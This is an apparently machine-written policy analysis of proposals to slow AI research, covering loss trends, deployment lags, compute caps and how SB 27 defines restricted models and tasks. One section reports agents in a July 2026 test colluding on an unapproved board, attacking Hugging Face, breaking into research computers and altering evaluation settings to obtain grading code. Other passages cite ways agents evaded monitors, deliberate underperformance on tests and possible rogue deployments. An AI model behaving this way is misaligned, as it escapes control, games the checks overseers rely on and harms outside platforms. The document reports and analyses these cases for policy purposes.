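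GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model, which scored about 0.76, began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 means the typical probability given to the correct next piece of text rose from about 40% to 47%.

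Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected straight lines to the record for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as developers add computation and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

The sevenfold figure doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are becoming more capable seven times as fast, because loss leaves out everything a model learns in post-training, including reinforcement learning (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Broader capability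 indices show no break in OpenAI's trend to match the break in its loss. On 5 December, METR researchers hypothesized that this may be because models differ in how well they use longer outputs (Techkoll, 2026, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*).

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small, and its models have not all split text into pieces the same way, which can change the scores. Mowshowitz, who writes the blog, doubts that this explains the result.

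Even if the acceleration is real, losses and dates alone don't show what caused it. The pseudonymous gw (2026) offers a mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI fixed its pretraining, applied two years of accumulated human ideas and then used computing power it previously couldn't exploit, loss would have fallen steeply with little help from AI. The losses and dates fit this explanation about as well as they fit AI-driven research. If gw is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

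### The July 2026 break-in

Much of the case that automated AI research is dangerous relies on an incident at OpenAI. In July 2026, the company was testing how well agents could find and exploit security flaws, and it meant to keep them isolated. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring them, rather than to steal the answers.

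On 19 July, five agents used others' earlier work to reach OpenAI's research computers. They ran commands there, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026).

All this happened during internal testing, so rules that apply only when a company releases a model would have come too late. SB 27's deployment lag wouldn't have prevented it either, because the agents were taking part in an evaluation, which the bill permits. The incident supports stronger isolation and closer monitoring more directly than it supports a restriction on AI research.

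The five agents' behavior is still relevant to such a restriction. They had to break into the research computers, but an agent that debugs training runs has permission to work on machines like these. If it behaved as they did, it could change the tests the company uses to decide whether the next model is safe, possibly without breaking in anywhere. That is a reason to examine a model carefully before giving it this work.

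Monitoring might catch such an agent, but OpenAI's monitoring had gaps. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) describes a three-week test by one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety group. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitors, and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the test began. OpenAI has since started monitoring every such run for its most capable models.

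### From faster research to loss of control

Measurements, though uncertain, show heavy use of AI in research and faster improvement at Anthropic. METR judges that AI causes most of that improvement, but some readers of the same data don't accept this. A runaway loop is a further inference from METR's judgement.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), a pseudonymous blogger's running thread, contains the most specific alternative explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited coding agents with that, because agents were still poor. Anthropic's progress doubled in late 2025, and nostalgebraist asks why this shouldn't be the same one-time gain from the same kind of training, reached later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*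 (April 2026) gives this some support. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models.

METR's report partly agrees, saying that factors other than AI probably contributed to the late-2025 acceleration. It disagrees about what has kept progress fast since then, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons. The two accounts imply different rates of future progress. After a one-time gain, Anthropic's models should improve at a faster but steady rate, whereas a strengthening loop should make the rate keep rising.

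The published scores are too few to settle how the rate of progress has changed. One could argue from Anthropic's public models alone that Mythos was a single jump and the rate never changed, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the scores of unreleased models rule that out. However, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before also fits the data quite well.

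Even if AI is making research faster, progress need not keep accelerating. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three stages. Better models must do more research work, that work must add to the total research effort without waiting for chips, and the added effort must produce better models. For progress to keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, the gain from each full loop must outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Davidson thinks METR's findings make the first stage look much stronger than expected but change the picture of the second only slightly. Davidson still considers an intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates all the way to superintelligence, "far from inevitable". METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers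 described "signs of life".

Specialists were worried before these measurements existed. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The company researchers see more of the evidence, but they also work among people who expect rapid progress, so it's hard to know how much weight to give the difference.

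People could also lose control of AI systems without any explosion. Before the July break-in, METR published a study of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which its *Progress Report* (2026) summarises. METR judged it plausible that agents working inside these companies were able and motivated to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without people's knowledge. A minimal rogue deployment is still a long way from one that people couldn't shut down.

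Anthropic's larger fear is that the rare misbehaviour of today's models could become more common and harder to understand as each model helps to build the next. Nobody has yet observed this across generations of frontier models. Testing for such flaws during a deployment lag would help only if the model couldn't tamper with the tests or recognise that it was being tested.

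## How much would a restriction slow AI development, and what would it cost?

Published estimates of the delay range from about two weeks, for a 14-day wait, to about a year, for a strict cap on the computing power used in research. Most come from the AI Futures Project, whose members want AI development to slow down, and all depend on uncertain assumptions. The effect of a deployment lag depends mainly on how much weaker the permitted models are than the newest ones, and on whether research is limited by skilled work or by chips.

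### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that AI multiplies a company's research labour by 4. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests picturing this as a company that would do equally well without AI if its technical staff could fit four hours of work into every hour. Suppose also that the multiplier doubles every six months. Nine-month-old models are then one and a half doublings behind, so using them divides the multiplier by 2^1.5, or about 2.8, and leaves about 1.4.

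The earlier model, which multiplied the square roots of labour and computing power, is one case of a general formula in which methods improve at a pace proportional to:

labour^a × compute^(1−a)

The exponent a measures how much labour matters. If a is 0.5, as in the earlier model, the nine-month lag makes methods improve about 40% more slowly. If a is 0.2, research depends mostly on chips, and the slowdown is about 19%. With a 14-day lag, the slowdown is less than 3% even if a is 0.5.

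The starting multiplier of 4 hardly affects these percentages, which depend on a and on how many doublings fit into the lag. But it limits how much any restriction could achieve, because researchers can always work without AI. If a is 0.5, banning AI from research altogether would halve the pace.

The percentages apply only to progress in methods. If half of a company's overall progress comes from larger training runs, the nine-month lag would slow its models' improvement by about 20%, not 40%.

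The delay accumulates over several generations, because each new model arrives later and so starts helping with research later. But when progress is slower, old models also go out of date less quickly. For example, if the multiplier took ten months to double instead of six, a nine-month lag would slow progress on methods by about 27% with a = 0.5.

### Is research short of labour or of chips?

Nobody has measured well how easily AI companies can replace chips with research labour. The main attempt, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the standard measure of this, the elasticity of substitution (σ). If σ is above 1, better work, such as more careful experiment design, can make up for scarce chips. If σ is below 1, extra labour achieves less and less until the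 company gets more chips.

Over those years, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. Whitfill and Wu looked at how much more computing power per employee the companies used as a result, and estimated σ at 2.58. They then tried a model in which researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Those runs grew so quickly that each large experiment became more expensive even as chips became cheaper. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero and chips are scarcer than people, barring AI from research might not slow AI development at all.

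The data can't show which model is right. They consist of 27 yearly observations, and the companies had not published how much computing they used for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research always used a third as much computing as training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They concede that this assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, which could badly distort their second estimate. A later estimate put experiments at 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs at only 10%, which is hard to reconcile with the one-third figure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-authored, cites that estimate and calls the 2025 findings inconclusive.

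Davidson argued in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that chips would probably not limit progress until late in an intelligence explosion. The argument uses a standard economic formula with a parameter ρ, which is below zero when labour and computing power can't fully replace each other. If both inputs have equal weight, unlimited labour on a fixed stock of chips can multiply the pace of progress by at most 2^(1/|ρ|). This limit is about 6 if ρ is −0.4, a value from American manufacturing that Epoch AI had used, and 32 if ρ is −0.2.

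Davidson finds a limit below 10 implausible. With abundant skilled labour, a company could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early and make every part of its software more efficient. Better methods also reduce the computation each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. In response to the objection that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, Davidson points out that methods kept improving over the previous decade even though the world could run fewer and fewer experiments of that size. Davidson tentatively estimated a 10–40% chance that AI could improve effective training computation at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

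The disagreement over ρ matters more for a future restriction than for one that starts today. If ρ is −0.4 and AI multiplies labour by 4, the nine-month lag in the worked example slows progress on methods by about 35%. Once AI multiplies labour by 1,000, the same lag slows progress by only about 7%, because even the older models supply nearly all the labour the chips can support. If Davidson is right that ρ is close to zero, the lag remains effective for much longer.

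In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on this question mixed. The limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. But researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI might improve these predictions.

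In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (November 2026), Tadepalli challenges METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration. Tadepalli points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more chips to test their ideas. If software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, accounting for those extra chips puts AI's share below 50%. Tadepalli concludes that limits on research computing deserve more attention. However, if the company bought the chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, a lag would also weaken its reason to keep buying them.

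A lag might slow research now, but it would delay AI development much less if no runaway loop were coming. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They roughly estimate the actual gain since coding agents appeared at 9%. They published this in September and expect the gain to rise. Lorica reports that in November METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year.

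### How much time would lags and caps buy?

A cap on research computing takes effect immediately because the company has fewer chips for research. A lag, which limits research to older models, does little while those models are nearly as useful as new ones, but its effect grows if AI starts improving faster. elifland and romeo tentatively judge caps to be similar to lags or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, and would otherwise support whichever was politically easier to pass.

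Because nobody knows the value of *a*, it makes sense to combine a lag with a cap on the computing power spent on making models more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example in which a company cuts the share of its computing power spent this way from 64% to 19%. If its research labour stayed the same, methods would improve about 46% more slowly if *a* were 0.5, and about 62% more slowly if *a* were 0.2. The cap therefore has its greatest effect when chips are the main limit, which is when a lag has its smallest effect.

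A cap would probably reduce labour too, because AI agents run on chips. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

A lag slows research most when AI is improving quickly. If AI multiplied labour by 32 and the multiplier doubled every three months, a nine-month lag would divide the multiplier by 8 and slow progress on methods by about 65%, with a at 0.5. The AI Futures Project considers this an advantage, because it thinks extra time is most valuable late in an intelligence explosion, when the danger is greater and AI systems can help more with safety. The advantage disappears if chips are the main limit by then. People who doubt that a runaway loop will happen might also accept a lag, since they would expect to lose little from it.

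Amodei has proposed an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the delay this would cause, using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports results from a separate run of the same model. The table compares both papers' results with estimates for stricter rules.

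| Restriction | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; about 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
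| 15% research compute cap from January 2027 | About a year to an intelligence explosion | Larsen and Dean |
| SB 27's lag and cap together | "Quite optimistically, a year or so" | Lifland and colleagues |

The delay to AI development can be longer than the wait because the wait applies to each new model. The delay is still short because researchers keep working with the best model they are allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the newest. Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that a wait of 60 to 90 days would not provide that much time.

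Lifland's figures assume that the 60- to 90-day wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. The figures are medians, and the results vary widely. Gould and Bostock used the same model as Lifland to produce their estimates, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

The one-year estimate for the cap is even rougher. Larsen and Dean published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they say they are not very confident in any detail of their proposal. They also think a year would most likely be too short to prevent AI from taking over, and they want governments to use that time to agree on something more durable.

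The AI Futures Project's members have a stake in how people read these numbers. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. Someone with that view has reason to present short waits as inadequate and strict caps as worthwhile. Their model may still be right, but a legislature should look for similar results from a model built by people who don't share their goal.

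Lifland and colleagues' main worry about SB 27 is its exemption for models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Methods are improving so quickly that a new model below the threshold can probably outperform the older, larger models that a lag of several months would allow. If the best exempt model were as useful as a three-month-old frontier model, a nine-month lag would slow the improvement of methods by only about 16% in the worked example with a = 0.5.

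The bill might also take effect too late. Its lag and cap are due to begin in April 2027. One of the group's forecasters gives May 2027 as the median date for AI that can match the best human researchers in the field, and the others' medians fall later that year.

### Safety research and lost benefits

A rule that barred new models from all research could slow safety work considerably by taking away researchers' best tools. In Anthropic's April experiment on supervising stronger models, Claude agents did far better than two human researchers. SB 27 and Anthropic's voluntary wait avoid this problem by allowing new models to work on safety.

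A safety exception would be risky because it would let the newest model work on its successor, in an area where sabotage could do great harm. The AI Futures Project supports lags partly because they delay the point at which AI could sabotage research and shape its successor to serve its own goals.

Companies could also claim that work to make models more capable is safety research. The AI Futures Project would allow exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop them if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade. It suggests reserving some computing power for safety research and requiring companies to publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that used this computing power for other research would pay the full cost of that research and have to share the results with its competitors.

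A restriction would also delay the benefits of AI. Chan and colleagues write that an intelligence explosion could bring forward medical cures and other technologies by years or decades, though they still want governments to develop ways to constrain one. If a restriction delayed a cure by a year, people who died in that year would lose the chance to benefit from it. Whether the delay is justified depends on how likely catastrophe is without it and how much the extra time would reduce the risk, and nobody has good estimates of either.

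Customers would lose little at first, and a cap could improve their service for a while. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share of computing power that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%, and the share for research that does not make models more capable rises from 4% to 11%. Later, customers would wait longer for better models.

It may be possible to reduce the risk of catastrophe without slowing research much. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that can shift computing power to safety research from customers, from research that makes models more capable, or from both. In the model, if development at full speed had a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, taking the computing power from customers, mostly early on, would reduce the chance to 51%. The best policy that also cut capability research would lower it by at most one more percentage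 point.

That result counts against a cap, but it depends on how far safety research reduces the risk, which Gan has to assume. The model also sets upper limits in advance on the delay to any new capability and on the service customers may lose, so it can't show whether a much longer slowdown would be worthwhile.

Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that a steadier pace might cause little or no overall delay. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. This is a good argument for more careful development but a weaker one for a lag, since Parrack doesn't show that using older models for research would have prevented these setbacks.

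### Falling behind China

Amodei rejects a pause partly because it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. A lag could have a similar but smaller effect. If American companies are only a few months ahead, a nine-month lag could leave their researchers using weaker models than their Chinese competitors use.

Parrack replies that America's real advantage is its computing power, which is about nine times China's. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this would let the American company do research about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally capable models. It could give up some of that speed without falling behind.

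We can roughly test this reply with the worked example. Suppose the American company is four months ahead and must use nine-month-old models, while its Chinese competitor uses its own newest one. The American researchers' models are then five months behind the competitor's, which makes their research about 1.3 times slower if a is 0.5. Their extra chips would still leave them about 1.4 times as fast as the competitor. If the Chinese company obtained the newest American model, which the lag allows its developer to sell, the advantage would fall to about 1.1.

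Adding a strict cap could eliminate the advantage. If both companies had used 64% of their computing power for this research and the American one had to cut its share to 19%, it would have only about as much research computing as its competitor. If it also faced a nine-month lag, it would probably fall behind. Parrack's argument therefore supports a lag or a moderate cap better than it supports the strictest combination of the two.

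The American lead may also be less secure than it looks. Chinese companies can steal model weights or research secrets, or train their own models to imitate the output of American ones. Parrack argues that slower development would give American companies time to improve their security. The AI Futures Project argues that a slowdown in America would also slow China, because there would be less to copy. This would help little if Chinese researchers found the next important method themselves, or if the United States failed to keep advanced chips out of China.

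Within the United States, a rule could favour companies it doesn't cover. Lifland and colleagues note that under SB 27, start-ups could use the largest developers' new models for AI research without waiting. Chan and colleagues warn of a worse possibility, in which a government uses a badly designed power to slow every company except one it favours.

### What happens when the rule ends

Progress delayed by a restriction may arrive all at once when the restriction ends. If a legislature repealed the nine-month lag in the worked example, researchers would gain nine months of model improvements in a day. Their labour multiplier would jump from 1.4 to 4, and methods would immediately start improving about 1.7 times as fast, assuming a = 0.5.

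A capability freeze could cause a larger jump in research labour when it ended, because the gap between the newest models and the permitted ones would keep growing. If the multiplier on research labour would otherwise have doubled every six months, a two-year freeze could leave up to four doublings unused, enough to multiply research labour by 16. The increase would probably be smaller, since the freeze would also slow the development of stronger models.

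Companies could prepare for the end of a restriction. The AI Futures Project warns that during a complete pause, companies might generate training data and save it for later. They could also stockpile ideas and buy chips. OpenAI's sudden improvement in early 2026 may have been a small example of stockpiling ideas, if it came from applying two years of accumulated research at once.

A regulator could reduce the jump by shortening the lag a few weeks at a time or raising the permitted capability level in steps, checking the results before going further. That would work only if the restriction ended as planned. If a court struck down the law, companies could immediately start using every model they had held back.

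## What would count as using a restricted system?

An inspector couldn't tell whether a company had broken the law without knowing which models the law restricted and which tasks it treated as AI research, even with a perfect record of every model the company ran and everything each model wrote. Scher (2026) lists 28 mechanisms for verifying limits on research in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, but deliberately leaves open which research a government should forbid. SB 27 must answer that question, and the version introduced on 7 December 2026 leaves several gaps.

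### Drawing the line by training computation

Training computation is fairly easy to check. A developer can multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time, and an auditor can compare the result with the company's machines and electricity bills. The total doesn't change if engineers later give the model better tools. Mowshowitz reports that AB 1, the California bill on embedded evaluators, would use the same threshold of 10^25 FLOP as SB 27.

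Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computation. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability tenfold each year. A new model just under 10^25 FLOP would then match a nine-month-old model that took about 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and a two-year-old model that took 10^27. This is why Lifland and colleagues object to SB 27's exemption for models below the threshold.

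How quickly small models catch up depends on the kind of improvement. Scher cites evidence that the benefits of several of the most important discoveries depend on the scale of training. But *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found that others help even small models trained with little computing power. One example is layer normalization, which keeps the numbers passing through a network in a stable range.

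Training computation also doesn't measure ability gained afterwards. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points out that many laws are based on the assumption that ability comes from larger pretraining runs, while companies increasingly get it by letting a model reason for longer before it answers. In comments on a California working group's draft report, the legal research group LawAI adds distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one.

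SB 27 may allow some distillation of restricted models. The bill forbids developers to use a restricted model's output to materially improve frontier models, but a distilled model below 10^25 FLOP isn't a frontier model. The prohibition may therefore not stop a company from making such a model and using it directly for research. However, the bill's list of permitted uses doesn't include distillation, which suggests that it isn't allowed. The legislature could resolve this ambiguity by adding a sentence to the bill.

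Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption. If it were removed completely, the restriction would also cover the many small language models that a laboratory trains only as experiments. LawAI advises more generally that lawmakers keep updating thresholds, since a fixed one can come to cover harmless models or miss dangerous ones.

Lifland and colleagues also worry that a company could escape the compute cap by moving its research to smaller models, because spending on those models doesn't count towards the bill's $1 billion test.

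SB 27 measures the compute cap in operations and lets each developer choose how to count them. Most AI chips can do more operations per second when they use less precise numbers, so the same hour of work on the same chip can produce different totals. Lifland and colleagues warn that a developer could choose its counting method, and assign its chips to tasks, to minimise its reported research share. Companies with a wider mix of chips would have more ways to do this.

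### Drawing the line by age

An inspector who can tie a model to a particular file of weights, for example with a hash, needs only a date to check a deployment lag. SB 27 counts the lag from when the weights "were last changed". Taken literally, this includes fine-tuning, a short period of further training that adapts a model to a task. The lag would then restart whether fine-tuning only made an old model more polite or taught it much of what a newer model can do, so the inspector would not have to judge which changes matter.

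Engineers often round a model's weights to make it cheaper to run. Rounding adds no ability, but it changes most of the numbers in the file, so it could also restart the clock under this definition. Conversely, a company might fine-tune a model and argue that it never changed the original weights, because engineers can store the effects of fine-tuning in a small separate file that the computer combines with those weights when the model runs. A better definition would ignore rounding and count anything the model learns from further training as a change, wherever the company stores it.

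A model's age is only a rough guide to its capability. An alternative lag described by elifland and romeo would let a developer use any model no more capable than the ones it had trained a set number of months earlier. This would restrict a strong new model below 10^25 FLOP and allow a weak new one, but the regulator would have to measure capability instead of checking a date.

### Drawing the line by public release

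Anyone can check whether a company sells a model, but it is harder to know whether customers get the same model as the company's researchers. According to company documents cited in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), Anthropic gave its staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during the late stages of training, and OpenAI used a pre-final version of GPT-5.5 internally. If a public-release rule treated each snapshot as a separate model, researchers could use only the final version, and only after its release. If it treated them all as one model, a company could release a weaker version and keep a stronger one for research.

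The European Union's AI Act has a related problem because it exempts models that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo considers it an open question whether, and how far, the Act covers internal deployment. A model that helps both researchers and the personnel department arguably has more than one purpose. But a company could reserve a model for its researchers and claim the exemption for the use that SB 27 is meant to restrict.

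### Drawing the line by measured ability

Ability is closest to what lawmakers worry about, but no test can yet show that a model lacks an ability. A test shows what the model did with particular instructions, tools and time. A model that fails might still succeed with better instructions or a little extra training, and some models may deliberately do badly. The forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* inferred that the UK's AI Safety Institute had only shallow access when it tested that model. It warned that users with more time and later techniques might find dangerous abilities that such an evaluator missed.

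A capability freeze could avoid this problem by setting the legal limit at a fixed test score. The inspector would only have to check whether the model exceeded that score under stated conditions, not whether it lacked the ability. This would make the law easier to apply, but a capable model that did badly on the test could lawfully do research.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a simpler measure called perplexity. It puts pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, on a different scale, where lower numbers still mean better prediction. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.5, which means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among two and a half equally likely pieces of text.

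Pachocki proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. The proposal would restrict which models companies build, but a capability freeze could use the same measure to keep any model with a loss below the limit out of AI research.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with the company's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but argued that it has three drawbacks as a limit. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, loss leaves out gains from reinforcement learning and can shift when developers change how they train or test the model. A limit on loss would also push developers towards more reinforcement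 learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make progress.

Kaplan's figures show that loss can rank models badly. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and scored 137, while o3 had a loss of about 0.902 and scored 149. A freeze on models with a loss below 0.89 would therefore have kept GPT-4.5 out of research but allowed o3, the stronger model.

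OpenAI's history raises the same doubt. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Yet capability scores across the industry rose faster from April 2024, as reasoning models arrived, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used 19 open-weight reasoning models to estimate how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch index rose by about 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models. Such a limit could therefore at most halve the rate of progress, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75% for the remaining share. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to the leading companies' models. Under a real limit, those companies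 would also have more reason to look for improvements outside pretraining.

Developers could also manipulate the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that never produces the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily spot that trick, but to find subtler ones they might have to read the training code and data, and train the model further to see what it could really do. If a company had an ordinary reason to change its training objective, it might also be unclear whether the change counted as cheating.

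Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think a shared set of test documents could make different companies' scores comparable, and that regulators could improve the standard over time. Kaplan would instead combine measures of general ability, ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. For a restriction on research tools, the speedup measure seems more relevant than perplexity, because much of a coding agent's skill comes from reinforcement learning.

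### Which tasks are AI research?

The table sorts common tasks by how SB 27 would probably treat them during the lag, based on Lifland and colleagues' summary of the bill. Every case assumes that a covered developer gives the task to its own restricted model.

| Task | Probable treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code for the next frontier model's training | Covered | It automates frontier AI research |
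| Generating training data for the next frontier model | Covered | The output goes into frontier training |
| Taking tests of its own abilities | Exempt | The bill permits evaluation |
| Summarising AI papers for a customer | Exempt | The bill permits serving customers |
| Grading another model's outputs | Disputed | The grades may serve training, safety or both |
| Speeding up the code that runs on chips | Disputed | The same code may serve customers and train models |
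| Summarising papers for the developer's researchers | Disputed | It helps research but may not automate it |
| Safety research that also improves capability | Disputed | It is both permitted and forbidden work |

The name of a task, such as grading, isn't enough to decide whether the restriction should apply. If the restricted model grades the next model's answers and training rewards high scores, the grades are part of frontier training and the lag should cover them. If it grades the answers to find out whether the next model would help someone make a weapon, the work looks like safety testing. But the developer could save those grades and use them for training later, so the inspector would have to track them after the test ended.

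Chip code is harder to classify because the benefit to training may be incidental. Suppose a restricted model writes code that makes a common calculation 1% faster, and the developer uses that code to serve customers. If the same code makes a $500 million training run 1% cheaper, the company saves $5 million. The legislature would have to set a threshold for whether that "materially" improves training. A clearer rule would let the developer use the code for customers immediately but not for frontier training until the lag ended. An inspector could check that by looking at the training code.

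That approach wouldn't work for summaries of research papers, because a summary may leave no trace in the code. A summary of fifty papers on how to order training documents could save a researcher a week, or it could be little more useful than a search engine. A ban on all such help would be simple to state but hard to enforce, and losing the summaries would probably slow research less than losing help with coding.

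Safety research is the hardest kind to separate from capability research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has people compare a model's answers and trains it towards the ones they prefer, grew partly out of safety research and became a standard way to make chatbots useful. A method that lets a weak model supervise a stronger one could help people control future systems and help companies train them.

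Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capability as capability research, even if it also improves safety. Their rule would make it harder for companies to relabel capability work as safety work, but it would also restrict some valuable safety research. This overlap also matters in Gan's model, where a regulator loses little by committing early to a fixed share of computing power for safety, unless the safety work also advances capability.

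Westover and Sheffield (2026) also prefer to count too much as capability research rather than too little. Their paper, *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, proposes a definition for compute caps. They want experts to apply it in much the same way, and they want it to still slow progress after companies have adjusted or renamed their projects. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but they allow exceptions so that companies can use their remaining computing power for safety and outsiders can keep using the models. If the line between counted and exempt work proved too hard to apply, they would consider dropping the exceptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development.

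They also treat work that needs little computation as negligible. That makes sense for a compute cap, but a deployment lag needs a definition that also works for small tasks, such as helping with a stalled training run.

### Research by customers and start-ups

When a start-up that the law doesn't cover does AI research with a restricted model, its work doesn't count towards the developer's compute cap. Lifland and colleagues worry mainly that the developer will still get the results. It could hire the start-up as a contractor, buy it, or read its published work.

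The bill forbids the developer to use the restricted model's output to improve frontier training, but that may not prevent this. If the ban covers output that the model produced for customers, it could reach any public program that a stranger wrote with the model's help. Developers use a lot of public software and usually can't tell which lines came from which model. If the ban doesn't cover such output, the developer could pay someone else to do the forbidden research.

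A workable rule could cover research that the developer commissions, funds or arranges to receive, and exempt work that anyone can read or download. The inspector would then examine contracts, payments and shareholdings as well as computer records. An informal agreement between former colleagues would still be hard to prove.

The law would also have to deal with customer conversations that the developer later uses for training, because answering a customer is a permitted use, but the answer then becomes training data for the next model. Larsen and Dean put these conversations in a separate category, which takes 2% of computing power in their example.

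Covered developers may also be one another's customers. In Lifland and colleagues' summary, the lag applies when a very large developer uses "a frontier model", which could include a competitor's. A company trying to comply might not know when its competitor last changed the weights.

The lag could instead apply to everyone, which elifland and romeo call a uniform lag. This would remove the advantage of outsourcing, but either customers would have to wait for new models or the developer would have to stop them from using the models for AI research. In the second case, the developer would have to classify tasks for millions of users whose projects it knows little about.

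### A model finished in March and used in May

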